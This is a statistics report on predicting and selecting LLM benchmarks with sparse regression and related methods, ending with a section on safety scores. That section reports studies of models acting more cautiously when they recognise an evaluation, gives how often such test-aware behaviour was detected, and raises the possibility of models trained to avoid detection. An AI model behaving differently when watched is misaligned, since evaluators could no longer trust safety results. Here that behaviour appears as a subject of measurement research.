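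Suppose σ is 0.5, the penalty level is 0.35, and a benchmark is uncorrelated with the other 39. The lasso selects that benchmark only if its least-squares coefficient is above 0.35 in absolute value.

| Least-squares coefficient | Ordinary 95% interval | Adjusted for selection and signs | Adjusted for selection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | −0.84 to 0.62 | −0.05 to 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.54 to 1.05 | 0.54 to 1.05 |

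The adjustment hardly affects a benchmark that clears the penalty easily. For one that barely clears it, the ordinary interval excludes zero, but both adjusted intervals include zero. Lee and colleagues found something similar in diabetes data, where the lasso selected four variables and one was no longer significant after the adjustment.

The team should use the method in the last column of the table. It requires checking every pattern of signs, which is slow for hundreds of predictors but fast for three. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the intervals adjusted for signs always have infinite expected length. Each interval is finite, but a few are so long that the average diverges. In their simulations, the intervals adjusted only for selection usually have the same problem, except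 when the lasso keeps almost none or almost all of the predictors.

The variance σ² is also hard to estimate, because with more benchmarks than models the team cannot use a regression on all the benchmarks. Overestimating it is usually safe, but makes the intervals even wider.

Even a valid interval that excludes zero does not show that a benchmark is relevant to the target. In the earlier example, the interval for the irrelevant knowledge benchmark could correctly exclude zero, because knowledge scores do help predict the target when the regression leaves out true mathematical ability.

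### Knockoffs

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) tests each predictor, here a benchmark, against a decoy called a knockoff. The knockoff keeps the original's correlations with all the other benchmarks but is as different as possible from the original. Shuffled columns make poor decoys because they lose their correlations with the real benchmarks.

The analyst fits a lasso to the originals and knockoffs together, lowers the penalty, and records which member of each pair enters first and at what penalty level. For an irrelevant benchmark, either is equally likely to win. The number of knockoffs that win therefore estimates the number of irrelevant benchmarks that win. The stricter version, knockoff+, names all the benchmarks that win at or above some penalty level, using the lowest level at which

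(1 + number of winning knockoffs) / (number of winning benchmarks) ≤ target rate

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of listed benchmarks that don't belong there, at or below the target rate. But the numerator is at least 1, so the method must name at least ten benchmarks or none at a 10% target, and at least five or none at 20%. A list of three requires a target of at least one third, so at lower targets knockoff+ cannot confirm the short lists that make the lasso attractive.

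Barber and Candès also give a version without the added 1, which can name fewer than ten benchmarks at a 10% rate. Its guarantee replaces the false share with the number of false names divided by the sum of the list's length and 10. A procedure that always named a single benchmark, always wrongly, would score 1/11, or about 9%, and satisfy the guarantee.

The team could not build these knockoffs anyway, because the method needs at least as many models as benchmarks. A later version, model-X knockoffs, avoids this requirement but needs the joint distribution of the benchmark scores, which is hard to learn from 15 models. Its usual selection rule also has the same minimum.

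The reward-model study has more models than candidates, so the original method is possible there. The study's five predictors could pass only if the target rate were 20% or more, and at 20% only if no knockoff entered the model before its original at as high a penalty level. With five predictors recorded per run and a cutoff of 90%, stability selection bounds the expected number of false selections at 0.9. Even if all five predictors passed either method, about one could still be false, and neither method would account for the similarity among the Qwen models.

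### What zero and non-zero coefficients mean

A benchmark missing from a sparse regression can still be important, though readers often assume it isn't. In the reward-model study, the benchmark most strongly correlated with the target is ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, yet its coefficient is zero. HumanEval also has a coefficient of zero, while HumanEval+, which reuses its problems with stricter tests, does not. This difference doesn't show that coding matters only when the grading is strict.

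An estimated coefficient of zero means only that the benchmark improved the fit too little, given the selected benchmarks, to offset its penalty. In the team's table, this can easily happen to a benchmark with a true coefficient of 0.70σ. To claim that a benchmark is irrelevant, the team would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters, and no method above gives such an interval with 15 models.

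A non-zero coefficient also does not show that what the benchmark measures causes the outcome. Regression compares different existing models, whereas a causal claim is about what happens when a developer changes one of them.

The reward-model study includes such a comparison, testing one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, before and after each stage of Tulu 3 training. Reward models built on these versions scored as follows.

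| Version | Overall score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| After training on preferences | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 80.2 | 78.5 |

The last stage focused on mathematics, yet the reasoning score fell by 1.6 points. The paper calls this somewhat surprising and points out that 69% of the reasoning questions are about code. With one training run per stage, the drop may be noise, but the 11-point overall gain from fine-tuning is less likely to be. That gain is evidence of how a training stage affects one base model, which is closer to what a training team needs than a coefficient is. To test coding ability specifically, the team would train several base models with and without extra coding data and compare their scores on the target.

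### Wording a report can defend

The wording should depend on the strongest evidence the team has. Here A, B and C are the selected benchmarks.

| Evidence | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| One lasso fit | "At this penalty level, the lasso kept A, B and C." |
| Lower error than both baselines on held-out families | "A, B and C predicted the target for unseen families with a typical error of 5 points. Other sets may do as well." |
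| Frequent selection in subsamples | "The lasso selected A in 85% of runs on half the models." |
| A selection-adjusted interval that excludes zero | "A is associated with the target after allowing for B and C, assuming independent models." |
| Repeated training experiments | "Training that improved the skill A measures also improved the target." |

When the method selects one near-duplicate benchmark in some subsamples and another in others, the report should name them as "A or B". It should also give the number of models and model families, list all the candidate benchmarks, and explain how the team chose the penalty level, because readers cannot judge the selection without this information.

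The reward-model study supports the claim that a combination of five predictors ranked its 40 models better than any single benchmark did. This result may not hold for new models, because the study compared the rankings on the same 40 models it used to fit the final regression. The imaginary team will probably get no further than the second row of the table. It can then suggest A, B and C to its training staff as candidates for a training experiment, but it can't claim that they are the abilities that drive the target.

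## Methods to use when the lasso's conditions fail

Fifteen models are too few to reliably find the few benchmarks that matter among 40 correlated ones. Methods other than the lasso can do better by adding an assumption or using more data. Which assumption is reasonable depends on whether the analyst wants to fill in missing scores, choose benchmarks or explain a target.

### Filling in missing scores

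Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their predictor BenchPress. It assumes that a model's average level and two hidden factors account for all of its scores.

1. Put percentage scores on the logit scale, then standardise each benchmark using its known scores.
2. Give each model an offset, the average of its known standardised scores. The formula also has an overall level and an offset for each benchmark, but standardising has already set these to zero.
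3. Give each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂. Choose them so that u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ matches what the offsets leave unexplained, with a ridge penalty of 0.1 on their squares.
4. To find these numbers, hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed and run one small ridge regression per model. Then hold the models' numbers fixed and do the same for each benchmark. Repeat, and average the results from several random starting points.
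5. For each missing score, add the offset to u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, then undo the standardising and the logit.

Suppose a benchmark has a mean logit of 0.4 (a score of about 60%) and a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that is usually 0.5 standard deviations above average would have a predicted score of 69%. If the two factors add another 0.3 standard deviations, the predicted score rises to 74%.

The fit estimates 434 factor numbers from 2,604 known scores. For a model with only five known scores, it can use patterns in the scores of the other 83 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the median error of 4.6 points by hiding half of each model's known scores.

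They also considered predicting each benchmark from several others in one regression, but a pair of benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common. A regression with seven predictors and an intercept has eight coefficients, too many to determine from five models. They instead fitted a separate regression for each predictor and gave more weight to those that explained more variance. These weights are still noisy, because with five models an unrelated benchmark explains more than 20% of the variance about 45% of the time.

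A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then revealed some of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures are too favourable because they include the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are automatically zero, so the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on hidden scores. With five revealed, it is the 40th percentile. The errors of 3.93 and 4.55 points for the two short lists of benchmarks also include the listed benchmarks as exact predictions.

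A language model can also predict benchmark scores. Given scores from five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points with the models' and benchmarks' names and 4.70 points without them. The names probably help because GPT-5.5's training data included published results, which would be of little use for an unreleased model.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* replaces the two-factor assumption with a broader one. Its network, MatrixFormer, learned to fill in missing entries by training on more than a million artificial tables, so its assumption is that real tables resemble those. The paper compares MatrixFormer with a ridge-type predictor based on the correlations between benchmarks. The errors below are in standard deviations, with up to 15 benchmarks revealed per model.

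| Score matrix | Filled | MatrixFormer | Ridge-type predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 models, 114 benchmarks | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| 83 models, 49 benchmarks | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| 5,452 models, 57 subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

On the second matrix, an older version of the BenchPress data, the ridge-type predictor did about as well as guessing each benchmark's mean. On the first matrix, a single cross-validation fold accounts for much of MatrixFormer's lead. Without that fold, the errors are 0.602 and 0.637. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* tested an earlier pretrained network on the first matrix with five benchmarks, and the network explained 6% of the variance, compared with 61% for a ridge-type predictor.

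None of these error figures gives a range for an individual prediction. Huang and Gu give confidence intervals for missing answers and for models' ranks on each factor, as well as for hidden capabilities. Their theory assumes that every answer is equally likely to be missing, and that the numbers of models and questions both grow large. Their main simulations had 1,000 rows and 500 columns, so the intervals could be badly wrong with 15 models.

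The imaginary team's table is missing only the sixteenth model's score on the expensive test. The ridge baseline from the cross-validation step is a safer choice here than BenchPress. BenchPress would start from the model's average score, much like the baseline, but then add a two-factor correction that can barely be estimated from 15 models.

### Choosing which benchmarks to run

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* recommends facility location, a method named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Yao and colleagues (2026) had already used it to select benchmarks. A benchmark's cover is its highest correlation with any benchmark on the short list, or zero if that correlation is negative, so a benchmark on the list has a cover of 1. At each step, the method adds the benchmark that most increases the total cover.

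| | Algebra | Geometry | Python | Debugging | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Geometry | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Python | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Debugging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Translation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Algebra has the highest total, 3.2, so it goes first. Geometry has the next highest total but would now add only 0.1, because algebra already covers it at 0.9. Python would add 0.8, raising its own cover by 0.5, debugging's by 0.2 and translation's by 0.1. Debugging and translation would each add only 0.7, so Python goes second.

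If some benchmarks cost more to run than others, the analyst divides each benchmark's gain by its cost. If Python cost ten times as much as debugging, the analyst would choose debugging second. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a limit of 1% of the questions, this adjustment raised the explained variance from 37% to 84%.

Facility location uses only pairwise correlations between benchmarks (except to break exact ties), and each correlation can be computed from only the models scored on both benchmarks. A closely related method, explained variance, measures how well the selected benchmarks together predict each benchmark. This requires inverting the matrix of correlations among the selected benchmarks, which amplifies errors when there are few models.

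The paper compares the methods on 11 score matrices with lists of three, five and ten benchmarks, which gives 32 comparisons. Facility location predicted held-out models significantly better than random lists in 16 of these and never significantly worse. Explained variance beat facility location significantly in six comparisons, but by at most half a percentage point of variance.

Careful selection stops helping when too few models have scores on the same benchmarks. On the older BenchPress data, no method did significantly better than random selection. The estimated correlations implied that five benchmarks chosen by explained variance would explain 76% of the variance in the other scores, but those five predicted held-out models' scores worse than the mean did. On the matrix with 118 models, facility location explained 61% of the variance when the correlations were estimated from about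 nine-tenths of the models, but 14%, the same as a random list, when they were estimated from about 12.

The imaginary team has only 15 models but no missing scores, so its correlations are more precise than those. They are still rough, since an observed correlation of 0.79 on 15 independent models has a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.93. If two benchmarks had only eight models in common, the interval would run from 0.19 to 0.96.

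A complete table of scores for 30 models may be enough to choose benchmarks. On HELM Lite, the paper used 30 older models to choose five benchmarks and then predicted the scores of 61 newer models. Facility location explained 72% of the variance, compared with 38% for random lists of benchmarks. Part of the 72% came from predicting that the newer models would differ from the older ones as a group. Measured against the newer models' own average, facility location explained 37%, still the most of any method.

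The expensive target should be among the columns to predict, even though the team doesn't want to select it. In a matrix of text-embedding tasks, the paper barred each type of task from the short list in turn. Including the barred tasks among those to predict raised their explained variance from 67% to 71%.

### Explaining a target

The team needs coefficients it can interpret to tell its training staff which abilities to work on. The examples here assume 15 independent models, a correlation of 0.79 between every pair of benchmarks, and a residual standard deviation of 0.5.

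**A few predictors fixed in advance.** The team could name three benchmarks before looking at the target scores and fit ordinary least squares. The p-values are then valid without adjustment for selection, provided the usual regression assumptions hold. The 95% interval for each coefficient extends about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, so the team could detect only large effects.

This approach assumes that the other 37 benchmarks add nothing. If the target reflects only overall capability and correlates at 0.79 with every benchmark, each of the three gets a coefficient of about 0.31, although none is more closely related to the target than the other 37 are.

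**One general index plus one candidate.** The team could instead regress the target on a single named benchmark and the average of the other 39. In the same example, the candidate's coefficient falls to about 0.03, because the average now accounts for overall capability. The interval widens to about 0.6 on either side, because the average predicts most of the candidate's variation. This method assumes that one index captures everything else that affects the target. The team must also name the candidate in advance, because the best of 40 candidates would often look important by chance.

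**Bayesian shrinkage** keeps all 40 benchmarks but adds a prior, a statement of how large the coefficients are likely to be. Suppose a benchmark is uncorrelated with the others and has a least-squares coefficient of 0.3. The table shows the 95% intervals under two normal priors centred on zero.

| Prior standard deviation | Interval with 15 models | Interval with 150 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.04 to 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
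| 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

With 15 models, whether the interval includes zero depends on the choice of prior, but with 150 the two priors give nearly the same result. The team's 15 models also provide no information about 26 of the 40 directions in which the coefficients can vary, so with a normal prior with equal variances, the posterior in those directions is the same as the prior.

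A quick calculation can rule out some priors. Forty independent coefficients, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, imply an expected variance of 40 × 0.25 = 10 for the predicted target, but a standardised target has a variance of 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 implies a variance of 0.4, which is plausible.

The horseshoe prior suits an analyst who expects a few large effects. It gives coefficient βⱼ a normal distribution with standard deviation τλⱼ, where τ is shared by all benchmarks and λⱼ is drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution, whose values are usually modest but occasionally very large. A small τ pulls most coefficients close to zero, but a large λⱼ allows βⱼ to stay large. If two benchmarks are near-duplicates, the posterior can put the effect on one in some draws and on the other in the rest, so the analyst can see that the data do not separate them. The horseshoe still assumes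 sparsity, so an analyst who expects a general factor could instead centre the coefficients on a common positive value.

The team should write down its priors before fitting, include one sparse and one dense, and report only conclusions that hold under both.

### Adding information

Evaluating more models would help most, but it is expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a leaderboard that cost about $40,000 for nine models on nine agent benchmarks, or roughly $500 per score.

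**Item-level answers** reduce score error. Tolochinsky and colleagues want to find the best model on a benchmark without running every model on every question. Like augmented inverse propensity weighting, their method corrects its predictions with real answers to random questions, but the predictions come from hidden factors. If predicted and real answers correlate at ρ, this can reduce the variance of a model's estimated score by a fraction ρ². At ρ = 0.7, 50 questions would give about as precise a score as 98 questions without predictions. Their method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than one that used only observed answers. The team could measure its sixteenth model this way on part of the expensive test, although 15 models may be too few to predict individual tasks well.

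Extra questions reduce the score error in the target's residual variance, but not the part that reflects real differences between models that the benchmarks do not predict. If the residual variance is 0.25, of which 0.05 is score error, even unlimited questions would only reduce it to 0.20. That helps about as much as going from 15 models to 19.

The team also cannot treat 15 models and 500 questions as 7,500 independent rows. If a model's residuals on different questions have a correlation of just 0.05, ordinary standard errors for the benchmark coefficients would be about five times too small.

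For **several related targets**, a group lasso with the penalty λ Σⱼ √(Σₜ βⱼₜ²) keeps or drops benchmark j for all targets t at once. With four targets whose residuals are independent, the largest chance effect among 40 irrelevant benchmarks, averaged across targets, typically falls from 2.4 standard errors to 1.7. Nearly doubling the number of models would have a similar benefit. The gain shrinks if a model that beats its prediction on one target tends to do so on all of them, which is likely for agentic tests that use the same tools. The method also assumes that the same benchmarks matter for every target.

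**Small models and training checkpoints** are the cheapest extra rows. But checkpoints from one training run resemble each other even more than models in the same family do, so 20 of them may add little more information than one new model. Many weak models also score close to zero on a hard agentic test, so they provide no information about what separates strong models.

A wider range of ability can also make benchmarks harder to tell apart. Suppose general ability and specific skill each account for half the variance in frontier models' scores, so benchmarks correlate at 0.5. If adding weak models triples the standard deviation of general ability, the correlation rises to 0.9. The irrepresentable condition's margin for three true predictors then falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the lasso needs many more models to select the right benchmarks.

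Older models can be poor substitutes for the same reason. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* tests this on Epoch AI's data, using 119 models released before January 2025 to predict the scores of 158 later ones, most of them much stronger. No method tested could predict the differences among the later models. Facility location seemed to explain 64% of the variance only because it correctly predicted that the later models would score higher as a group. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise conclude that a few scores from a new model help more than additional older models.

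Before relying on extra rows, the team should check whether they reduce the error on held-out frontier models.

### Matching the method to the job

The model counts below are rough guides drawn from the examples and studies in this report. They apply to models that are close to independent.

| Job | Models | Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill many gaps in a table | 80 or more | BenchPress or a pretrained network | New models follow the same patterns as old ones |
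| Predict one target for a similar model | About 15 | Ridge on the average score | One general factor is enough |
| Predict a target for a much stronger model | Any | A random sample of the target's tasks | The sample is large enough |
| Choose benchmarks to run | 30 or more, with few gaps | Facility location | Correlations stay stable |
| Choose benchmarks to run | About 12, with many gaps | Choice by cost, reliability and subject | The analyst's judgement is sound |
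| Test one named skill | 15 or more, for large effects | General index plus one candidate | Everything else acts through the index |
| Compare a few named skills | 15 or more, for large effects | Least squares on predictors fixed in advance | Other benchmarks add nothing |
| Weigh all 40 benchmarks | About 15 | Bayesian shrinkage under several priors | The priors are realistic |
| Find a few unknown predictors | About 200 | Lasso after removing the general factor | Few specific skills matter, and their effects are large |

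## Applying these methods to safety scores

So far the imaginary team has tried to explain a capability score, for software engineering. It might instead want to explain a safety score, such as how often a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals). Safety scores tend to fit the lasso's assumptions less well than capability scores do.

### How safety tables differ

Published safety scores are scarce, so n is often even smaller than for capabilities. In the public matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, only one of the 133 benchmarks is labeled "safety". A team usually has to run such tests itself, and some models end up without usable scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. Only 18 models had usable scores on three of them, and only five had scores on the fourth.

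Many safety rates are also close to 0% or 100%. When Wang and colleagues tested jailbreak resistance with one published template, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Lasso theory assumes a linear relationship with similar residuals for all models, which is implausible when half the scores are exactly 0% or 100%.

Tests also change between versions. Averaging over three jailbreak templates left no model at the ceiling and raised the correlation with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, from 0.50 to 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. A column that mixed scores from before and after this change would violate the assumption that one coefficient applies to every model.

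There is no answer key for harm, so an AI judge usually decides whether a response is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied the scoring methods of five benchmarks to the same responses from 13 open models. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own method rated 97.4% of responses unsafe, while the other four methods rated about 12% to 45% unsafe. The order of models in the middle of the ranking also changed with the scoring method, and one model's rank ranged across nine positions, so standardising the scores would not remove the differences. If a predictor and the target share a judge, the standard corrections for score error no longer apply.

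Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, simulated this with system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Caution on every question raised a model's estimated safety by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 84%. As with a biased judge, repeating the test would not reveal the problem. The lasso would then explain behaviour in tests, which may differ from behaviour in use. If some developers' models recognise tests more often than other developers' models do, the residuals of models from the same developer will also be correlated.

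### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of safety scores across models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and took the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. It used each model's position on this component as its capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher means safer.

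| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
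| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safety advance, a practice they called safetywashing. The strong negative correlation between WMDP safety scores and capability is unsurprising, because the benchmark tests knowledge and correct answers lower the safety score.

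The choice of metric can determine whether a benchmark appears to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score on a knowledge test had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its results. On the same test, calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

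Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its headline metric, F1, correlated at 0.76 with knowledge scores, compared with 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified. A model can also game F1 by answering "unsafe" every time, which gives a score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. An analyst should therefore choose the metric before looking at the target.

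Correlations from 26 models are imprecise. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval for the jailbreak result would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.1. The 2024 figure is also a poor guide to current models. In newer models, Wang and colleagues found that knowledge and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41, using different attacks.

### Recent studies across models

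Few studies so far compare safety scores across models, and they mostly use correlations or factor models, not the lasso. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest, and it also includes 17 capability benchmarks for comparison.

| Study | Safety benchmarks | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 39 | 53, from 31 families | Tests of the same safety concept often correlate weakly |
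| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 8 | 134 in the factor analysis | Three factors explain 77% of the variance |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Up to 22 | Benchmarks rank the same models differently |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 5 | 13 | Scoring methods seem to matter more than prompts |

These results make a single general factor a poor starting assumption for safety. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explains only 47% of the variance. They prefer three factors, which are strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and behaviour on requests where the harm depends on context, but they cannot clearly rule out two. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor, but within a single jailbreak benchmark, where the questions may mostly measure strictness.

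The average-score baseline can fail for the same reason. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average of two standardised scores that correlate at −0.7 has only 15% of the variance of either one, because most of the difference in strictness between models cancels out.

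Grouping benchmarks by name is also risky. Desai and colleagues find that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, follows scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it follows scores on other bias benchmarks. A group lasso with a "bias" group would keep or drop BBQ and the other bias benchmarks together, even though they may measure different things.

A correlation found in a few models can also disappear when more are added. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues compared, accuracy at recognising harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

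### Explaining jailbreak resistance

Suppose the imaginary team now has a jailbreak-resistance score for each of its 15 models, three from each of five developers. The candidate explanations for the scores are general capability, the developer, and how often a model refuses openly harmful requests. With so few candidates, the team could use least squares, since fitting an intercept for each developer and coefficients for capability and refusal rate would leave eight degrees of freedom.

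In real data, Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers differed in jailbreak resistance even after adjusting for knowledge scores, with an effect size of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values from 0.41 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim, and the differences may not be due to safety training, since developers also differ in base models, training data and much else.

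The team cannot solve this by adding a column for safety training if each developer trains in its own way. The columns "made by developer A" and "trained with A's method" are then identical, with 1 for A's three models and 0 for the rest. Suppose A's models score 12 points higher than the others. No penalty can show how to divide those 12 points between the two columns, and raising the penalty level only shrinks their estimated total.

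Measuring safety training as a number doesn't separate its effect from the developer's. Suppose the five developers used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million safety-training examples, and their models' average resistance was 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. After standardising, a single training coefficient of 7.1 points reproduces these averages, while the developer columns need coefficients whose absolute values add up to 12. The lasso penalises that sum, so it selects training. But if the team gives each developer an unpenalised intercept, the same data produce a training coefficient of zero at every positive penalty. More models from the same developers would not separate the two effects unless the amount of training varied within a developer.

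The team needs models that differ in safety training but share a developer and base model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models include three "abliterated" ones, which other people had modified to stop them refusing requests. Two of these were among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and scoring methods the researchers tried. This is better evidence that refusal behaviour matters, but it doesn't show which developer's training works best. To learn that, the team would have to train the same base model in several ways.

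Refusal rate causes a different problem, because it partly measures the target itself. The lasso would probably select it first, but that could be because both scores measure refusing. Safety training may also work by making models refuse more often. If that is the only way it increases jailbreak resistance, then the true coefficients on training and developer are zero once refusal rate is in the regression, even though training caused the difference. The team should leave refusal rate out when it compares developers. It should separately check how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing almost everything.

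Capability is easier to include, but its relationship with resistance is hard to estimate. With 15 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.34 would have a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.73. The team could report at most that resistance differed between these developers' models after adjusting for measured capability.

### Dropping safety tests that others predict

A developer may want to stop running a safety test if other benchmarks predict its score well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench look like candidates, given their correlation of 0.89. Shorter tests can also work well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, chosen according to a model's earlier answers, produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard.

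A prediction method can be accurate on average and still miss rare, severe failures. Suppose a method uses other benchmarks to predict how often each of 15 models helps with dangerous requests. Its predictions are off by 1 percentage point for 14 of them, but for the fifteenth it predicts 2% when the true rate is 40%. The median error is still 1 point, and the mean is only 3.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large misses would dominate the mean. That is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but a safety test exists largely to catch such misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that their method cannot reliably predict a model whose scores do not resemble those of any other model in the table.

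If a team has seen no surprises in 14 models, that is only weak evidence that the next one will be predictable. Even if the models are independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a surprise is 19%. If they provide only as much information as five independent models, the limit is 45%.

Removing questions carries a similar risk. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues exclude questions on which every model got the same result, because they cannot help rank the models. But a question that every past model answered safely could be the most important one in the test if a new model fails it.

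Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, removed questions with similar wording from four capability benchmarks. At one setting, this cut about three-quarters or more of the questions, and the ranking of 66 models still had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. But on the three benchmarks they checked, models had the same result on a removed question and its closest remaining neighbour only 58% to 64% of the time. Results agreed almost as often on pairs of questions matched on topic and difficulty. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that aggressive pruning may omit "rare but important capabilities", especially in safety-critical evaluation.

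Predictions can still help a team decide which tests to run first. Among the 20% of predictions that Zeng and Papailiopoulos rate most reliable, the median error is only 1.8 points. A team could start with the tests that have the least reliable predictions or cover the most serious harms. If a score then falls outside its prediction interval, the team should read the model's responses and check whether the judge or the test version has changed.

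A score that matches its prediction is less informative. A model that recognises every safety test and acts cautiously in each could have highly predictable scores but behave differently in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for unusual patterns of answers and caught at least 90% of models that were cautious only on some questions, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the consistently cautious models. All of these models were following a prompt, and a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

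Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to monitor models during development, when running every test on every checkpoint would cost too much. Before release, developers should still run the full tests for severe harms, even if they think they can predict the results.
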